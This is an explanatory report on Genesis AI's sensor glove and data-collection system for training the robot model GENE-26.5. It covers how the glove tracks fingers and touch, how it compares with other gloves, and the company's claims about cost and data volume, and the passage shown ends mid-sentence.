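# Genesis AI's sensor-glove data engine for training the robot model GENE-26.5

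## Why do robot makers want recordings of human hands?

GENE-26.5 is an AI model that controls robot arms and hands. The robotics company Genesis AI announced it on 6 May 2026, along with a sensor glove for people and a human-sized robot hand. The glove records how a worker's fingers move and what they touch, and the model trains on those recordings and on video. The company shaped the robot hand like a human one so that the robot can repeat the movements with little adjustment. Its press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), claims a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the human hand and the robot hand. The company's term "data engine" refers to the whole system of devices, people and software that gathers training data and feeds it to the model.

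The company calls GENE-26.5 a robot foundation model, meaning one large model that trains on varied data and is meant to control a robot in many tasks. The number stands for May 2026. A video released the same day shows a robot cooking a meal, pipetting liquid in a laboratory, solving a Rubik's Cube and taping wires into bundles. The robot in the video did not yet have the new hand. According to Genesis AI's technical post *GENE-26.5* (2026), the model currently runs on an earlier hardware platform, and the new hand is the "next step". The video therefore shows what the model could do without the three-way match the company is working toward.

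Zhou Xian, who completed a robotics doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2024, and Théophile Gervet, a former researcher at Mistral AI and Skild AI, founded Genesis AI. The company has offices in Paris and in San Carlos, California. It first announced its plans publicly on 1 July 2025, along with $105 million in seed funding. Eclipse and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI brings in $105M to build universal robotics foundation model* (2025). *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) gives the founding year as 2024, while Built In's company profile, *Genesis*, gives 2025. *Ex-Mistral employee raises $105m for AI and robotics startup* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the company had launched six months earlier, near the turn of the year, which probably explains the two dates.

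In a press release, Genesis AI (2025) originally proposed to train a model on a mixture of simulated data and recordings from real robots, and did not mention gloves. Ten months later, recordings of people had become central to the plan.

### Learning from observations and actions

In imitation learning, a robot learns from recorded examples of a task. Each example is an episode, one attempt from start to finish, which software divides into short time steps. For every step the recording pairs an observation with an action. The observation consists of whatever the robot's sensors register at that moment: camera images, proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joint positions and movements) and sometimes tactile sensing, which measures contact and pressure on the skin of the hand. The action is the command that went to the motors next, for instance a target angle for every joint.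 Training adjusts the model until its own output, given the observation, comes close to the recorded action. In the simplest version it minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

where *o*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the recorded action and π(*o*ₜ) is the action that the model proposes. A ten-second grasp, recorded 30 times a second, yields 300 such pairs.

The formula cannot use a recording without *a*ₜ, and almost every existing record of hand work lacks it. A cooking video, for example, shows an egg breaking but doesn't record joint angles or how hard the fingers pressed. Language models never faced this problem, because the next word they should learn to produce is already in the text. Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from, as *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes at the start of its survey of robot training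 data.

Robots have far less training data than large vision-language models, a gap the roboticist Ken Goldberg describes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). In the abstract of a talk at NYU, Goldberg explained that the text and images used to train those models, converted to time at commonly accepted rates, come to something like 100,000 years. For comparison, Ye and colleagues converted parts of six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated, to a common format and ended up with 10,207 hours, or about 14 months of continuous recording, in 972,324 episodes averaging 38 seconds each. These hours also don't form one uniform dataset, because robot demonstrations record states and actions specific to a particular robot body. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) includes this in its definition of this type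 of data.

The comparison is loose because companies hold private data that surveys don't count, and nobody knows how many hours of handling objects a robot needs to match what a language model learns from its text. The Robot Report describes a heated debate between roboticists who want to collect more data and those who would rather program robots by conventional engineering. Goldberg favours combining the two by engineering robots that are good enough for commercial work, then collecting data while they do it. Genesis AI hopes to collect data from people who already do the work, so it wouldn't have to wait for useful robots, but this approach raises a different difficulty.

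### The embodiment gap

To use a laboratory pipette, a person wraps their fingers around the barrel and presses the plunger with their thumb. Many robots have a gripper with two jaws that can only open and close. Such a gripper has one degree of freedom, or one independent way to move. It needs that movement to hold the barrel, so it cannot also press the plunger. Even a flawless recording of the thumb is useless to this robot because it has no part that could make the same movement.

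Roboticists use the term "embodiment gap" for the differences between human and robot bodies that stop human movements from working unchanged on a robot. A five-fingered robot hand reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. If the robot's index finger is 88 millimetres long and the worker's is 80, copying the worker's joint angles exactly puts the tip of the outstretched finger 8 millimetres too far out. Genesis AI notes that a few millimetres can determine whether a manipulation succeeds. The usual remedy is retargeting, in which software computes the robot joint positions that best reproduce a recorded human movement. When the fingers differ in length, the software can preserve either the joint angles or the position of the fingertips on the object, but generally not both.

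The difference in shape is only part of the problem. *EgoMI* (2025), a paper on learning from head-worn cameras, also lists differences between humans and robots in viewpoint and in how they move. Genesis AI adds the softness of the skin, since a hard fingertip touches an egg differently from a soft one.

### What the existing recordings hold

Besides gloves, researchers have four established ways to record hand work in the physical world. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through the task using a matching pair of control arms, a virtual-reality headset or a motion-capture suit. With a hand-held gripper, a person does the task using a robot gripper detached from the robot, while a camera and tracking equipment record the motion. Egocentric video comes from a camera the worker wears. Third-person video, which includes most internet video, shows the worker from the outside.

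| Source | What it records | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's camera images, joint positions, commands and results | The way a person would do the job with bare hands | A robot, an operator and a reset after each attempt |
| Hand-held gripper | The gripper's movement and the view from its camera | The joint positions of a robot arm; separate finger movements | A gripper with sensors |
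| Egocentric video | The worker's own view of hands and objects | Forces, hidden fingers, robot commands | A wearable camera |
| Third-person video | Many people, places and tasks | Forces, robot commands, the worker's own view | Existing footage |

Teleoperation fits the formula for imitation learning best, because the recorded actions are commands that the same robot has already carried out. The data also captures the robot's flaws, so if a motor lags behind its command, the model learns to act with that lag. Human recordings lack this advantage, as Genesis AI acknowledges in its technical post.

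Teleoperation is expensive because every collection station needs its own robot and the operators often need training, as *YUBI* (2026), a paper on hand-held grippers, points out. Estimates of how much human recordings save vary widely. Genesis AI reports that its glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation in internal tests, but its press release doesn't identify the tasks or the measure of efficiency. A published comparison, *EgoHumanoid* (2026), found a smaller gain: people wearing a headset, motion trackers and a head camera produced demonstrations about twice as fast as operators steering a humanoid robot. This figure is better documented, but it doesn't refute Genesis AI's because the equipment and tasks differ. The news site The Next Web's article *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong* also reports a cost of up to $6,000 per hour for teleoperation,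 but it gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight.

Hand-held grippers let people record tasks without a robot but keep the part that touches the object, so the gripper's movement transfers to a robot almost directly. However, *EgoLive* (2026), a paper presenting a large egocentric dataset, notes that these grippers usually suit only particular robot designs. In a June 2026 talk, a co-founder of Genesis AI raised the more practical objection that mechanics, laboratory workers and cooks cannot do their jobs while wearing grippers. People can take grippers anywhere, but they have to stop working normally to use them. The recordings therefore show tasks performed for the sake of the recording, with a tool that rules out much of what fingers do.

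Video captures ordinary work in ordinary places, and a camera costs little. But software must reconstruct the hand's position from the image, and it is most likely to fail when the held object hides the fingers, which is often the most important moment. Cameras also don't measure force. *WHED* (2026), a paper on a wearable hand exoskeleton, attributes the frequent failures of robots trained on video without teleoperation recordings to this missing information. Third-person video requires another step to account for the difference between the recording's viewpoint and that of the robot's own cameras.

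Gloves promise to fill in what video lacks. They can follow a finger that no camera sees, and some record force. *WHED* nevertheless raises an objection that bears directly on Genesis AI's plan. Nothing in a glove prevents the wearer from making a movement that the robot cannot make, so a share of the recordings may turn out to be physically impossible for the machine. An exoskeleton avoids this by restricting the human hand to the robot's range of movement. (*WHED* presents such an exoskeleton, so its authors have a stake in the comparison.)

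### Scale against fidelity

Genesis AI sees the same trade-off between scale and fidelity in all these cases. Video from everyday life is plentiful but noisy and incomplete. Teleoperation and hand-held grippers give richer signals, but they need dedicated operators and a workplace organised around the recording. In its technical post, the company attributes this trade-off to the embodiment gap. It argues that if human movements worked on robots unchanged, the most plentiful source of data would also be an accurate one. The exoskeleton and the hand-held gripper make the person adapt to the robot. Genesis AI instead wants to build a robot hand that can do what the human hand does, so that workers can wear a thin glove and keep their usual habits.

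Independent researchers share much of this diagnosis. Ye and colleagues organize their survey around nearly the same trade-off, between how easily a source of data can grow and how directly a robot can use it. But they also include simulation, which fits the company's account badly because it produces large quantities of actions that a robot can execute, at almost no extra cost per hour. Its weakness is that simulated physics only approximates real physics. The trade-off is therefore strict only for recordings of the physical world. Genesis AI also has a simulator, but in the May announcement the company uses it mainly to test the model, and stresses that the model it tested in simulation had trained on no simulated data.

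Genesis AI also gives conflicting accounts of how far it has closed the embodiment gap. In its press release, the company claims "having closed the embodiment gap", but in the technical post published with it, the company acknowledges that the current hardware leaves room to reduce the gap further. The second statement is more credible because the post also describes the hardware.

In the meantime the company trains the model in two stages. Pre-training uses a large, varied collection of data, mostly recordings of people from gloves, egocentric video and third-person video, which the company puts at more than 200,000 hours. Fine-tuning then uses a small set of data for one task or one robot. Imperfect human recordings are attractive because they do not have to supply exact motor commands if they can teach the model how objects and hands behave. A short session of teleoperation can then teach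 it to control the particular robot. The more the model learns in pre-training, the less robot data it needs for fine-tuning. Genesis AI's goal, which it calls "instant deployment", is zero-shot performance, in which the robot does a task without any training data for that task. It has not reached this goal for the hardest skills in the May video, most of which took up to an hour of robot data each.

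## What does the glove measure, and how?

Genesis AI's technical post describes the glove's technology in one sentence, which says that the glove uses "EMF-based finger tracking and dense tactile sensing across the hand". The company's press release adds that the touch sensors are part of an "electronic skin", a general term for a thin, flexible sheet of sensors. Neither document gives specifications.

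TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel* reports that the glove is thin and wireless and carries a camera, and that the wearer has a second camera on their head. Dina also mentions headset cameras, but the claim that the glove itself has a camera comes from TechRadar. The technical post lists vision among the data in a glove recording but doesn't specify which camera supplies it. In a TechCrunch article reposted by AIChief, Gervet compared the glove's weight and comfort to those of the safety gloves many industries already use.

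### Locating fingers with a magnetic field

Genesis AI doesn't spell out "EMF", but in hand tracking the term usually refers to electromagnetic fields. *DexCap* (2024), a paper on a portable system for recording hand movements, uses it this way. So does *YOCO* (2026), a paper on glove calibration, which describes the MANUS Metagloves Pro as using EMF and Rokoko's Smartgloves as combining EMF with motion sensors. Genesis AI's glove very probably uses electromagnetic fields too.

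An electromagnetic tracker sends an alternating current through a small source coil, creating a changing magnetic field that induces a voltage in any loop of wire it passes through. *Distorter Characterisation Using Mutual Inductance in Electromagnetic Tracking* explains, for surgical trackers, that this voltage depends directly on the receiving loop's position. Electromagnetic gloves typically have sensors on the fingernails and a base station on the back of the hand, according to *Fiber Optic Sensing Glove for High Performance Dexterous Manipulation Capture*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Peiffer, Niehues and colleagues.

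Some designs, such as AuraRing, reverse the arrangement by putting the powered coil in a finger ring and the receivers in a wristband. *μTouch* (2026), which proposes a battery-free alternative, warns that a coil on the finger uses a lot of energy and can get hot enough to melt its plastic housing. Both problems matter for a battery-powered wireless glove, but Genesis AI hasn't disclosed where its coils are.

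The strength of the field falls with the cube of the distance, the relationship that *Magnetic Field Based Hand Tracking* (2022) uses to turn field strength into distance. If *B* is the field strength, *r* the distance from the source and *k* a constant that depends on the coil and its current, then

$$B = \frac{k}{r^3} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = \left(\frac{k}{B}\right)^{1/3}$$

The field weakens with the cube of distance, so halving the distance makes it eight times as strong. Suppose a fingertip is 100 millimetres from the source and a nearby object makes the field there 3% too strong. Software that assumes an undisturbed field would compute a distance of 100 × 1.03^(−1/3), or 99.0 millimetres, which is 1 millimetre too short. If the field were 10% too strong, the error would be 3.1 millimetres. For small disturbances, the percentage error in distance is about a third of the percentage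 error in the field.

The position error can grow as the finger moves away from the source, because the source's field weakens with distance while the disturbance may not. If the disturbance from the example keeps the same absolute strength, it shifts the measured position of a fingertip by only 0.06 millimetres at 50 millimetres from the source, but by 4.7 millimetres at 150 millimetres. The glove could therefore be accurate enough to track a closed fist but not an outstretched finger.

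The example leaves out direction. The field is twice as strong along the coil's axis as at the same distance to the side, so a single reading cannot determine a position. Trackers therefore combine readings from several coils, which they can tell apart by frequency, and solve for position and orientation together. Software then fits a hand model to the results to get joint angles. Peiffer and colleagues use a hand model with 22 joint angles, including two at the wrist.

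All of this locates the fingers relative to the back of the hand, but not the hand relative to the room. *DexCap* tracks the position of the palms with small cameras mounted on the hands, while Rokoko gloves record the fingers. The camera on Genesis AI's glove could also track the hand's position, or it could just provide a close view of the object. The company hasn't explained what the camera is for.

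Electromagnetic systems vary widely in accuracy, so a system's accuracy can't be inferred from the label "EMF-based". Commercial surgical trackers routinely achieve errors below a millimetre in ideal surroundings, according to *Distortion-Free Magnetic Tracking of Metal Instruments in Image-Guided Interventions*. The system in *Magnetic Field Based Hand Tracking*, which costs no more than tens of dollars, located a whole hand with an average error of around ten centimetres.

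### Hidden fingers and nearby metal

Even with many cameras, an object can hide the fingers. Peiffer and colleagues surrounded their participants with 20 calibrated motion-capture cameras and still lost sight of some markers on the fingers. They could test accuracy only when the cameras detected every marker on a finger, which excluded some of the hardest grasps. *Tactus* (Guan, Granberry and colleagues, 2026), another glove paper from Meta, cites an estimate that less than 10% of raw egocentric recordings of manipulation are usable for training.

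Magnetic tracking needs no line of sight, because flesh, eggs and cardboard boxes barely affect the field at the low frequencies that trackers use. A receiver on a hidden fingertip therefore gives the same reading as one in plain view. The readings also don't drift, because each one depends on the field at that moment instead of building on earlier estimates. *Feel Robot Feels* (2026), a paper on a competing glove, says commercial magnetic gloves have this advantage but are costly and sensitive to electromagnetic interference.

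*Electromagnetic tracking system with reduced distortion using quadratic excitation* describes two ways that metal disturbs the field. Ferromagnetic materials such as steel change the field's shape. The changing field also drives circulating currents, called eddy currents, in any material that conducts electricity, including aluminium and copper, and these currents produce their own magnetic fields. The receiver measures the combined field, so the software calculates the wrong position.

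Metal also distorts electromagnetic tracking in operating rooms. Technicians can map the distortion from stationary metal and subtract it, but *Enhancing electromagnetic tracking accuracy in medical applications* points out that calibrating beforehand cannot correct for moving metal. The paper proposes placing "witness sensors" at known positions to measure how far the field departs from its expected value, so that a trained model can correct for the difference. A glove could use a similar method, or check its finger positions against the camera images whenever the fingers are visible.

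Nearby metal matters for Genesis AI because the tasks in its May video involve a kitchen knife, a frying pan and a laboratory centrifuge. Vivian Sun, the company's vice president of commercial and strategy, gave TechRadar jet engine repair as an example of work that teleoperation cannot record, since nobody can build an engine inside a data-collection facility. A mechanic wearing the glove would be surrounded by metal and holding a steel tool. Having the field's source on the same hand would help, because the field is strong at short range, but the tool is just as close. Genesis AI has published no measurements of the glove's accuracy near metal.

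### Turning pressure into a signal

The touch sensors have to convert a squeeze into something electronics can measure. Many gloves use a film whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. Others use capacitors, pairs of conductors that store charge across a soft insulating layer. The capacitance is

$$C = \frac{\varepsilon A}{d}$$

where *A* is the area of the conductors, *d* the distance between them and *ε* a property of the insulator. If a fingertip squeezes the layer from 0.5 to 0.4 millimetres, the capacitance rises by 25%. Genesis AI hasn't disclosed which method it uses.

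Guan and colleagues describe a capacitive glove with 47 sensing locations, including eight on each fingertip. A machine knits both conductors into the fabric from insulated wire, which keeps the fingertips only 1.5 millimetres thick. To convert the sensors' signals into newtons, the researchers put the glove on an artificial hand and press an air-driven membrane against the whole glove at known pressures. Software then fits a separate cubic curve to each sensor. This takes under 23 minutes per glove. The smallest force the glove can reliably detect is 0.59 newtons, about the weight of an egg. Meta measured values 1.6 and 2.7 times as high for two commercial gloves, so all three can miss a very light touch.

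The calibration doesn't last, because the range of the glove's signal shrank by about 3% each time someone put it on and took it off. The researchers attribute this to fatigue in the stretched material and correct the readings again in every session. Genesis AI would need to make similar corrections if its glove's skin stretches with the hand, and a company that sends gloves to many workplaces cannot have an engineer present at the start of every shift.

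"Dense" is also a weak guide to quality. Published gloves have from 12 sensors (OSMO) to 548 (MIT's STAG) and 1,152 (ViTaM), according to *TacGlove*, a chapter of an online survey. Yet Guan and colleagues consider STAG's force estimates unreliable because nobody calibrated its sensors individually. They also deliberately left parts of the hand without sensors. Where the skin folds as a finger bends, the glove presses on itself and produces the same signal as contact with an object. Over the hollow of the palm, the fabric can hang clear of the skin and register nothing. Covering the whole hand, as Genesis AI says it does, would introduce both kinds of error unless the software removes them.

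Most of these skins measure only the force that pushes straight into the surface, not the sideways force, or shear, that holds up an object in a pinch. Suppose someone holds an empty 250-gram glass between two fingertips, pressing with 4 newtons on each side. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the value Guan and colleagues give for their fingertips on polished steel, each finger needs to press with at least 3.1 newtons, so the glass stays put. After 200 grams of water are added, each finger needs 5.5 newtons and the glass slides, but the pressure reading is still 4 newtons.

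A pressure skin can still pick up slip indirectly, and Guan and colleagues detect slip from their glove's combined data. Sensors that measure force along three axes, like OSMO's, record shear more directly. Temperature requires another kind of sensor. Without one, a hot pan and a cold pan produce the same recording. Genesis AI hasn't claimed that its glove measures shear, slip or temperature.

### Other ways to follow a hand

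The most common alternative to magnetic tracking is the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rotation speed. Software adds up the rotation over time to find the angle of each finger segment, so small errors add up too. If a sensor's reading is too high by a hundredth of a degree per second, the calculated angle will be 6 degrees off after ten minutes, which misplaces the tip of an 80-millimetre finger by about 8 millimetres. The software can use gravity to correct errors in tilt, but not in the horizontal direction a finger points.

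Many IMUs correct that direction with a compass sensor. Guan and colleagues left it out of their glove because steel and magnetic fields would disturb it, and instead used a head camera to correct the drift of the glove's 16 IMUs. Their average fingertip error during manipulation was 11.0 millimetres, which is enough to put a finger on the wrong side of a pipette's plunger.

*T-800* (2026) presents a glove with 18 IMUs that takes 800 readings a second, four times as many as Meta's. A sensor can only capture vibrations up to half its sampling rate, so a glove that samples 200 times a second misses everything above 100 hertz. The *T-800* team found substantial hand motion above that limit. It is less clear whether a robot needs data on that motion, because the team tested the recordings on models of robot hands and left training robots for future work. The sampling rate also doesn't determine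 how accurately the glove measures a fingertip's position.

Stretch sensors take a more direct approach by measuring how the glove deforms as the fingers bend. In February 2026 the University of Edinburgh announced such a glove, with liquid-metal electrodes inside silicone. It also tracks how far the fingers spread, which similar gloves often cannot do. When six people each made 30 hand gestures, the sensors identified more than 99% correctly. Recognising one gesture out of 30 is much easier than locating a fingertip, though, so this result is little evidence of precision. In a harder test with random movements, the team compared the glove's reconstruction of the hand with camera tracking and reported an improvement of almost 10% over current technologies. The researchers still want to add touch sensing across the palm. According to *YOCO*, the usual weakness of stretch-based gloves is that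 their readings change with the wearer's hand and the fit of the glove.

Of these gloves, the one by Peiffer and colleagues has the lowest fingertip error. An optical fibre runs along each finger, with three light-guiding cores and tiny reflectors every centimetre. Bending the fibre stretches the cores by different amounts, which shifts the wavelengths that the reflectors return. Software uses these shifts to reconstruct the fibre's shape. In two hours of recordings from five people, the average fingertip error was 7.2 millimetres, or 4.9 after a one-time factory calibration. Metal and drift don't affect the glove much. But five-metre cables connect the fibres to an instrument on a desk or cart, so it would be hard for a cook or mechanic to wear the glove at work.

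A wristband can track hand movements while leaving the fingers bare. *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data* (Ngowi, 2026) describes one that tracks muscles and tendons with ultrasound. In tests with eight volunteers, it reproduced hand gestures, including all 26 letters of American Sign Language, within 120 milliseconds. The wearer's fingers keep their full sense of touch, but the wristband has no fingertip sensors to record what they press on.

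| Glove | How it follows the fingers | Reported result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI | Probably an electromagnetic field | No accuracy figure | Nearby metal |
| Tactus, by Guan and colleagues | 16 IMUs and a head camera | 11.0 mm fingertip error | Drift when the camera's view is blocked |
| Fibre-optic glove, by Peiffer and colleagues | Shape of optical fibres | 7.2 mm fingertip error, 4.9 mm after calibration | Cables to a desk or cart |
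| *T-800* | 18 IMUs | 800 readings per second | Drift |
| University of Edinburgh | Liquid-metal stretch sensors | Over 99% of 30 gestures | Fit of the glove |

The two Meta figures show what the makers of a new glove can reasonably publish, but they don't establish a ranking because they come from different tasks and procedures.

### What Genesis AI has left out

The company hasn't published the glove's error in fingertip position, with or without metal nearby. It also hasn't published the sampling rate, which limits how fast a movement the glove can capture, or the number of touch sensors, their placement, and the smallest force they detect. It hasn't said how far the readings drift over a shift or how often the wearer has to recalibrate.

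None of these numbers would necessarily expose a trade secret. Robotics Center's brochure for its G1 glove lists 162 pressure sensors, an IMU that samples at 120 hertz and a response time below 0.2 milliseconds. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but a buyer could check them. Guan and colleagues wrote standard test procedures for force and hand position and applied them to their own glove and two commercial ones. Genesis AI or a customer could run the same tests.

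The glove's thickness should also be reported, because the company's plan depends on people working normally while they wear it. Guan and colleagues note that every glove changes how people grasp, and that tasks take longer as the material gets thicker. In their tests, the slowdown became measurable above 1.5 millimetres at the fingertip. Gervet's comparison with safety gloves is encouraging for workers who already wear them, but it doesn't show how the sensor glove affects someone who normally pipettes in thin latex gloves.

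### What the glove costs

Genesis AI and its executives have compared the glove's price with several alternatives. *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026) gives the only absolute figure, about $300 for a pair, and attributes it to the company. The article's summary mentions "$300 sensor gloves", which could be misread as the price of one glove. The last column of the table shows what each alternative would have to cost if a pair of gloves costs $300.

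| Claim | Reported by | Compared with | Implied cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 times less | Popa | Conventional teleoperation setups | $30,000 |
| 100 times cheaper in hardware | Genesis AI | "Typical options" | $30,000 |
| 50 times less expensive | TechRadar | The next product in the industry | $15,000 |
| 100 times cheaper | TechRadar | Teleoperation | $30,000 |

The comparisons with teleoperation are consistent with each other, and $30,000 is a believable price for a two-armed robot and the equipment to steer it. "Typical options" in the press release probably also means teleoperation equipment. Money Today's August interview with Gervet, *Eric Schmidt and Vinod Khosla Fall for Robot Company* (2026), repeats the factor of 100 but makes the comparison with "existing equipment", which is no clearer than "typical options".

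The factor of 50 is harder to accept. It implies that the next-cheapest comparable product costs $15,000, while the Edinburgh team made its glove for around £50. That glove isn't a direct competitor, because it is a laboratory prototype without touch sensing and £50 is only the cost of making it. Still, the claim holds only if "the next thing" excludes simpler gloves. Sun also told TechRadar that the gloves "will be" that much cheaper and couldn't quote a price, which suggests the figure is a forecast for mass production. It's unclear whether the $300 is the cost of parts, the cost of manufacturing or the selling price, and whether it includes the cameras.

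Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of data by a smaller factor, because labor also costs money. Suppose a $300 pair of gloves and a $30,000 teleoperation station each last for 1,000 hours of recording. The equipment then costs 30 cents an hour for the gloves and $30 an hour for the station. If the person recording earns $25 an hour, the totals are $25.30 and $55, and the gloves' hundredfold cost advantage shrinks to about twofold. The advantage would grow again if an employer were already paying the wearer to do the job, as Genesis AI intends.

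## How much data was collected, and how much came from gloves?

In its technical post of May 2026, Genesis AI reports that it and its partners collected over 200,000 hours of glove data, egocentric video and third-person video. This is the only figure the company has given for the size of its training data, and the post doesn't break it down by type. Gloves could account for a few hundred hours or for most of the total.

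Later reports don't give the missing numbers. Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* (2026), the June post that introduced the company's first complete robot, mentions neither hours of data nor gloves. When the company raised $500 million in November, its chief executive, Zhou Xian, said part of the money would pay for more data collection. *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation* (Marchandon and Sterling, 2026) reports this plan but gives no new total, and Dina doesn't give one either. The collection has probably grown since May, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

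It is also unclear what the 200,000 hours include. People who wear the glove also wear a head camera, so one hour of work yields an hour of glove data and an hour of egocentric video. If Genesis AI adds up the hours of each data type, it counts that hour twice. The company also says third-person video provides "internet-scale coverage", yet 200,000 hours would be a tiny fraction of the video on the internet. Either the company selected a small sample or it left most of this video out of the count.

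### Possible shares for the glove

The table shows the number of glove hours at three possible shares. The last column gives the time 100 people would need to record them, at six hours per person per day.

| Glove share | Glove hours | Other hours | Working days for 100 wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 198,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 180,000 | 33 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 167 |

Dina reports roughly 100 wearers for November, but Genesis AI wrote in its May press release that it was "engaging with partners to deploy the glove in real-world work environments", which suggests that few workplaces had it yet. For gloves to supply half the total, 100 people would have had to record for about eight months before the announcement. The company's own staff or hired collectors could have done some of this, so a 50% share isn't impossible. But a share of 10% or less fits better with a glove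 only starting to reach workplaces.

Egocentric video is much easier to get in bulk, because companies can buy it. 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, names the data supplier Maxinsights as the egocentric data partner for GENE-26.5. Maxinsights claims it can record 450,000 hours a month, enough to match Genesis AI's entire collection in about two weeks. These figures are the seller's own, from September, and Genesis AI didn't name its partners in May. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, a single purchase of video could provide more hours than the gloves had recorded in total.

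### What an hour contains

An hour of data from one of the three sources isn't equivalent to an hour from another, because they record different signals. Only a glove recording can supply measured finger positions and pressure for each of the 108,000 time steps in an hour (30 per second). Some third-person video doesn't show the hands. Genesis AI's technical post lists "refined hand state" and touch only for glove data.

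Internet video also tends to leave out parts of the work. A typical recipe video speeds up the chopping and omits mistakes, such as a failed first egg. A glove recording of a whole shift would include those mistakes and what the cook did next.

Such mistakes may be valuable. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a robot model from the American company Generalist AI that can recover when something goes wrong, for instance by using its other hand to remove a toy brick stuck in its gripper. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, suspects that this ability comes from training on unedited recordings in which people fumble and try again, but Generalist AI itself has no definite explanation.

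The glove's importance could also depend on how much the model learns from an hour of glove data compared with an hour of video. If the model learned as much from one hour of glove data as from ten hours of video, gloves would provide 9% of the learning if they made up 1% of the hours, 53% at 10% of the hours, and 91% at 50%. The factor of ten is only an example, since Genesis AI hasn't published a ratio. A single ratio probably doesn't exist, because the value of a recording depends on the task. A glove recording from a packing line contains nothing about eggs, while even a poor video of someone cracking one shows where the shell breaks and where the contents go.

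It is also unclear whether the company counted its hours before or after discarding bad recordings. Maxinsights describes its processing as a series of checks whose losses multiply. If 95% of the material passes each of four checks, about 81% (0.95⁴) is left, so 200,000 raw hours would yield about 163,000 usable hours. If 99% passes each check, 96% is left, or about 192,000 hours. The loss could be far greater for egocentric video, since Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that less than a tenth of raw manipulation footage is usable.

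### Hours and variety

Twenty thousand glove hours could come from 10,000 people who each recorded for two hours, or from ten people who each recorded for a working year. The total would be the same, but the second collection would contain only ten people's hands and habits, and perhaps a handful of workplaces.

Paid data collection can easily become narrow. 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据采集员* (2026), an account on the Chinese site Huxiu of a day's work as a data collector, describes people repeating the same movements for 200 to 250 yuan a day. Collectors who record without a robot usually stay at one site for two or three months. Applicants also need hands that fit a fixed size of collection glove. Any company that trains on data from a one-size glove will leave unusually large and small hands out of its dataset. The account isn't about Genesis AI, which hasn't disclosed what sizes its glove comes in.

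There are simple ways to measure variety. One is a formula that ecologists use to describe the diversity of species. If *pᵢ* is the share of hours that people spent on task *i*, the effective number of tasks is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If ten tasks get equal hours, *N* is 10. If one task takes 91% of the hours and the other nine take 1% each, *N* falls to 1.2, though the company could still truthfully advertise ten tasks. The same calculation works for people and places. One weakness is that someone must decide what counts as a separate task. For example, chopping a tomato and chopping a cucumber could be one task or two.

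Variety becomes harder to add as a collection grows, because each new hour is more likely to resemble an old one. Maxinsights makes this argument in 凤凰网, and says it therefore moves its collectors to new scenes every two weeks and sends them to car repair shops once it has enough restaurant kitchens. The supplier sells varied recordings, so it benefits from the argument, but the reasoning is sound. Genesis AI has not published the number of people, tasks and workplaces in its own data, or how the hours divide among them, which would show how varied the data is.

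### The trade-off between quality and quantity

The trade-off between scale and fidelity also applies to Genesis AI's three sources of human data, which the company describes as spanning "the quality–quantity Pareto frontier", the set of options where more of one means less of the other. Glove data sits at the quality end and third-person video at the quantity end. Egocentric video falls in between, and the company values it for showing natural behaviour and a wide range of real tasks.

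This is a reasonable description of the signals in each source, but it is less convincing as an account of overall quality, because natural behaviour is also a kind of quality, and the company designed its glove to preserve it. If the glove is light enough that people work as usual, a wearer with a head camera provides everything egocentric video does, plus finger and touch data. The only remaining advantage of plain video would be its quantity, so Genesis AI would have less reason to buy it as more people wore gloves.

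The glove's place at the quality end also depends on its accuracy, so the ranking of the sources can change from one task to the next. Near a mechanic's steel wrench, the glove's finger positions could be less accurate than an estimate from a clear camera image. They would almost certainly be more accurate than a camera estimate when a cook breaks an egg with the fingers out of sight.

Genesis AI's account, if correct, explains why a company would want all three kinds of data, but not how much of each to use. To find the right mixture, the company would have to train models on different proportions of glove data and video and compare the results. The post reports that more pre-training data improved the model, but it doesn't report results for different proportions.

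### Is the glove five times as efficient?

In its press release, Genesis AI claims that the glove collects data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation, and with better quality. The figure comes from internal testing, and the company hasn't published the protocol, the number of people involved, or the teleoperation equipment used. Five times is also the best result, so the average could be much lower.

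Gloves are plausibly faster than teleoperation, because people work more quickly with their own hands than through a robot. According to Phoenix's article, one teleoperated robot produces only a few hours of data a day. The twofold gain in *EgoHumanoid* also supports this, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what the tester counts.

A company could honestly report different speed advantages for gloves over teleoperation on the same task, depending on what it counts. In a made-up example, each attempt takes 20 seconds with gloves and 60 seconds by teleoperation, plus 10 seconds to reset the objects. In an hour the glove wearer makes 120 attempts and the operator makes 51, a ratio of 2.3. If 95% of the glove attempts and 70% of the teleoperated ones succeed, and the tester counts only successes, the ratio rises to 3.2. If faults also leave the robot idle for a third of the hour, the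 ratio reaches almost 5.

The result also depends on which remote-control setup the glove was compared with. Steering a two-jaw gripper is much simpler than steering two hands with 20 degrees of freedom each, and a delay between the operator's movement and the robot's makes either job slower. Genesis AI replaced the supplier's controller on its robot arms with its own faster one. If the operators in the internal test used the old controller, the comparison favored the glove more than it would have with the new one.

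More importantly, these ratios only compare numbers of recordings. Since glove recordings contain no motor commands, the robot might need more of them to learn the same task, along with some teleoperation. A more useful measure would be

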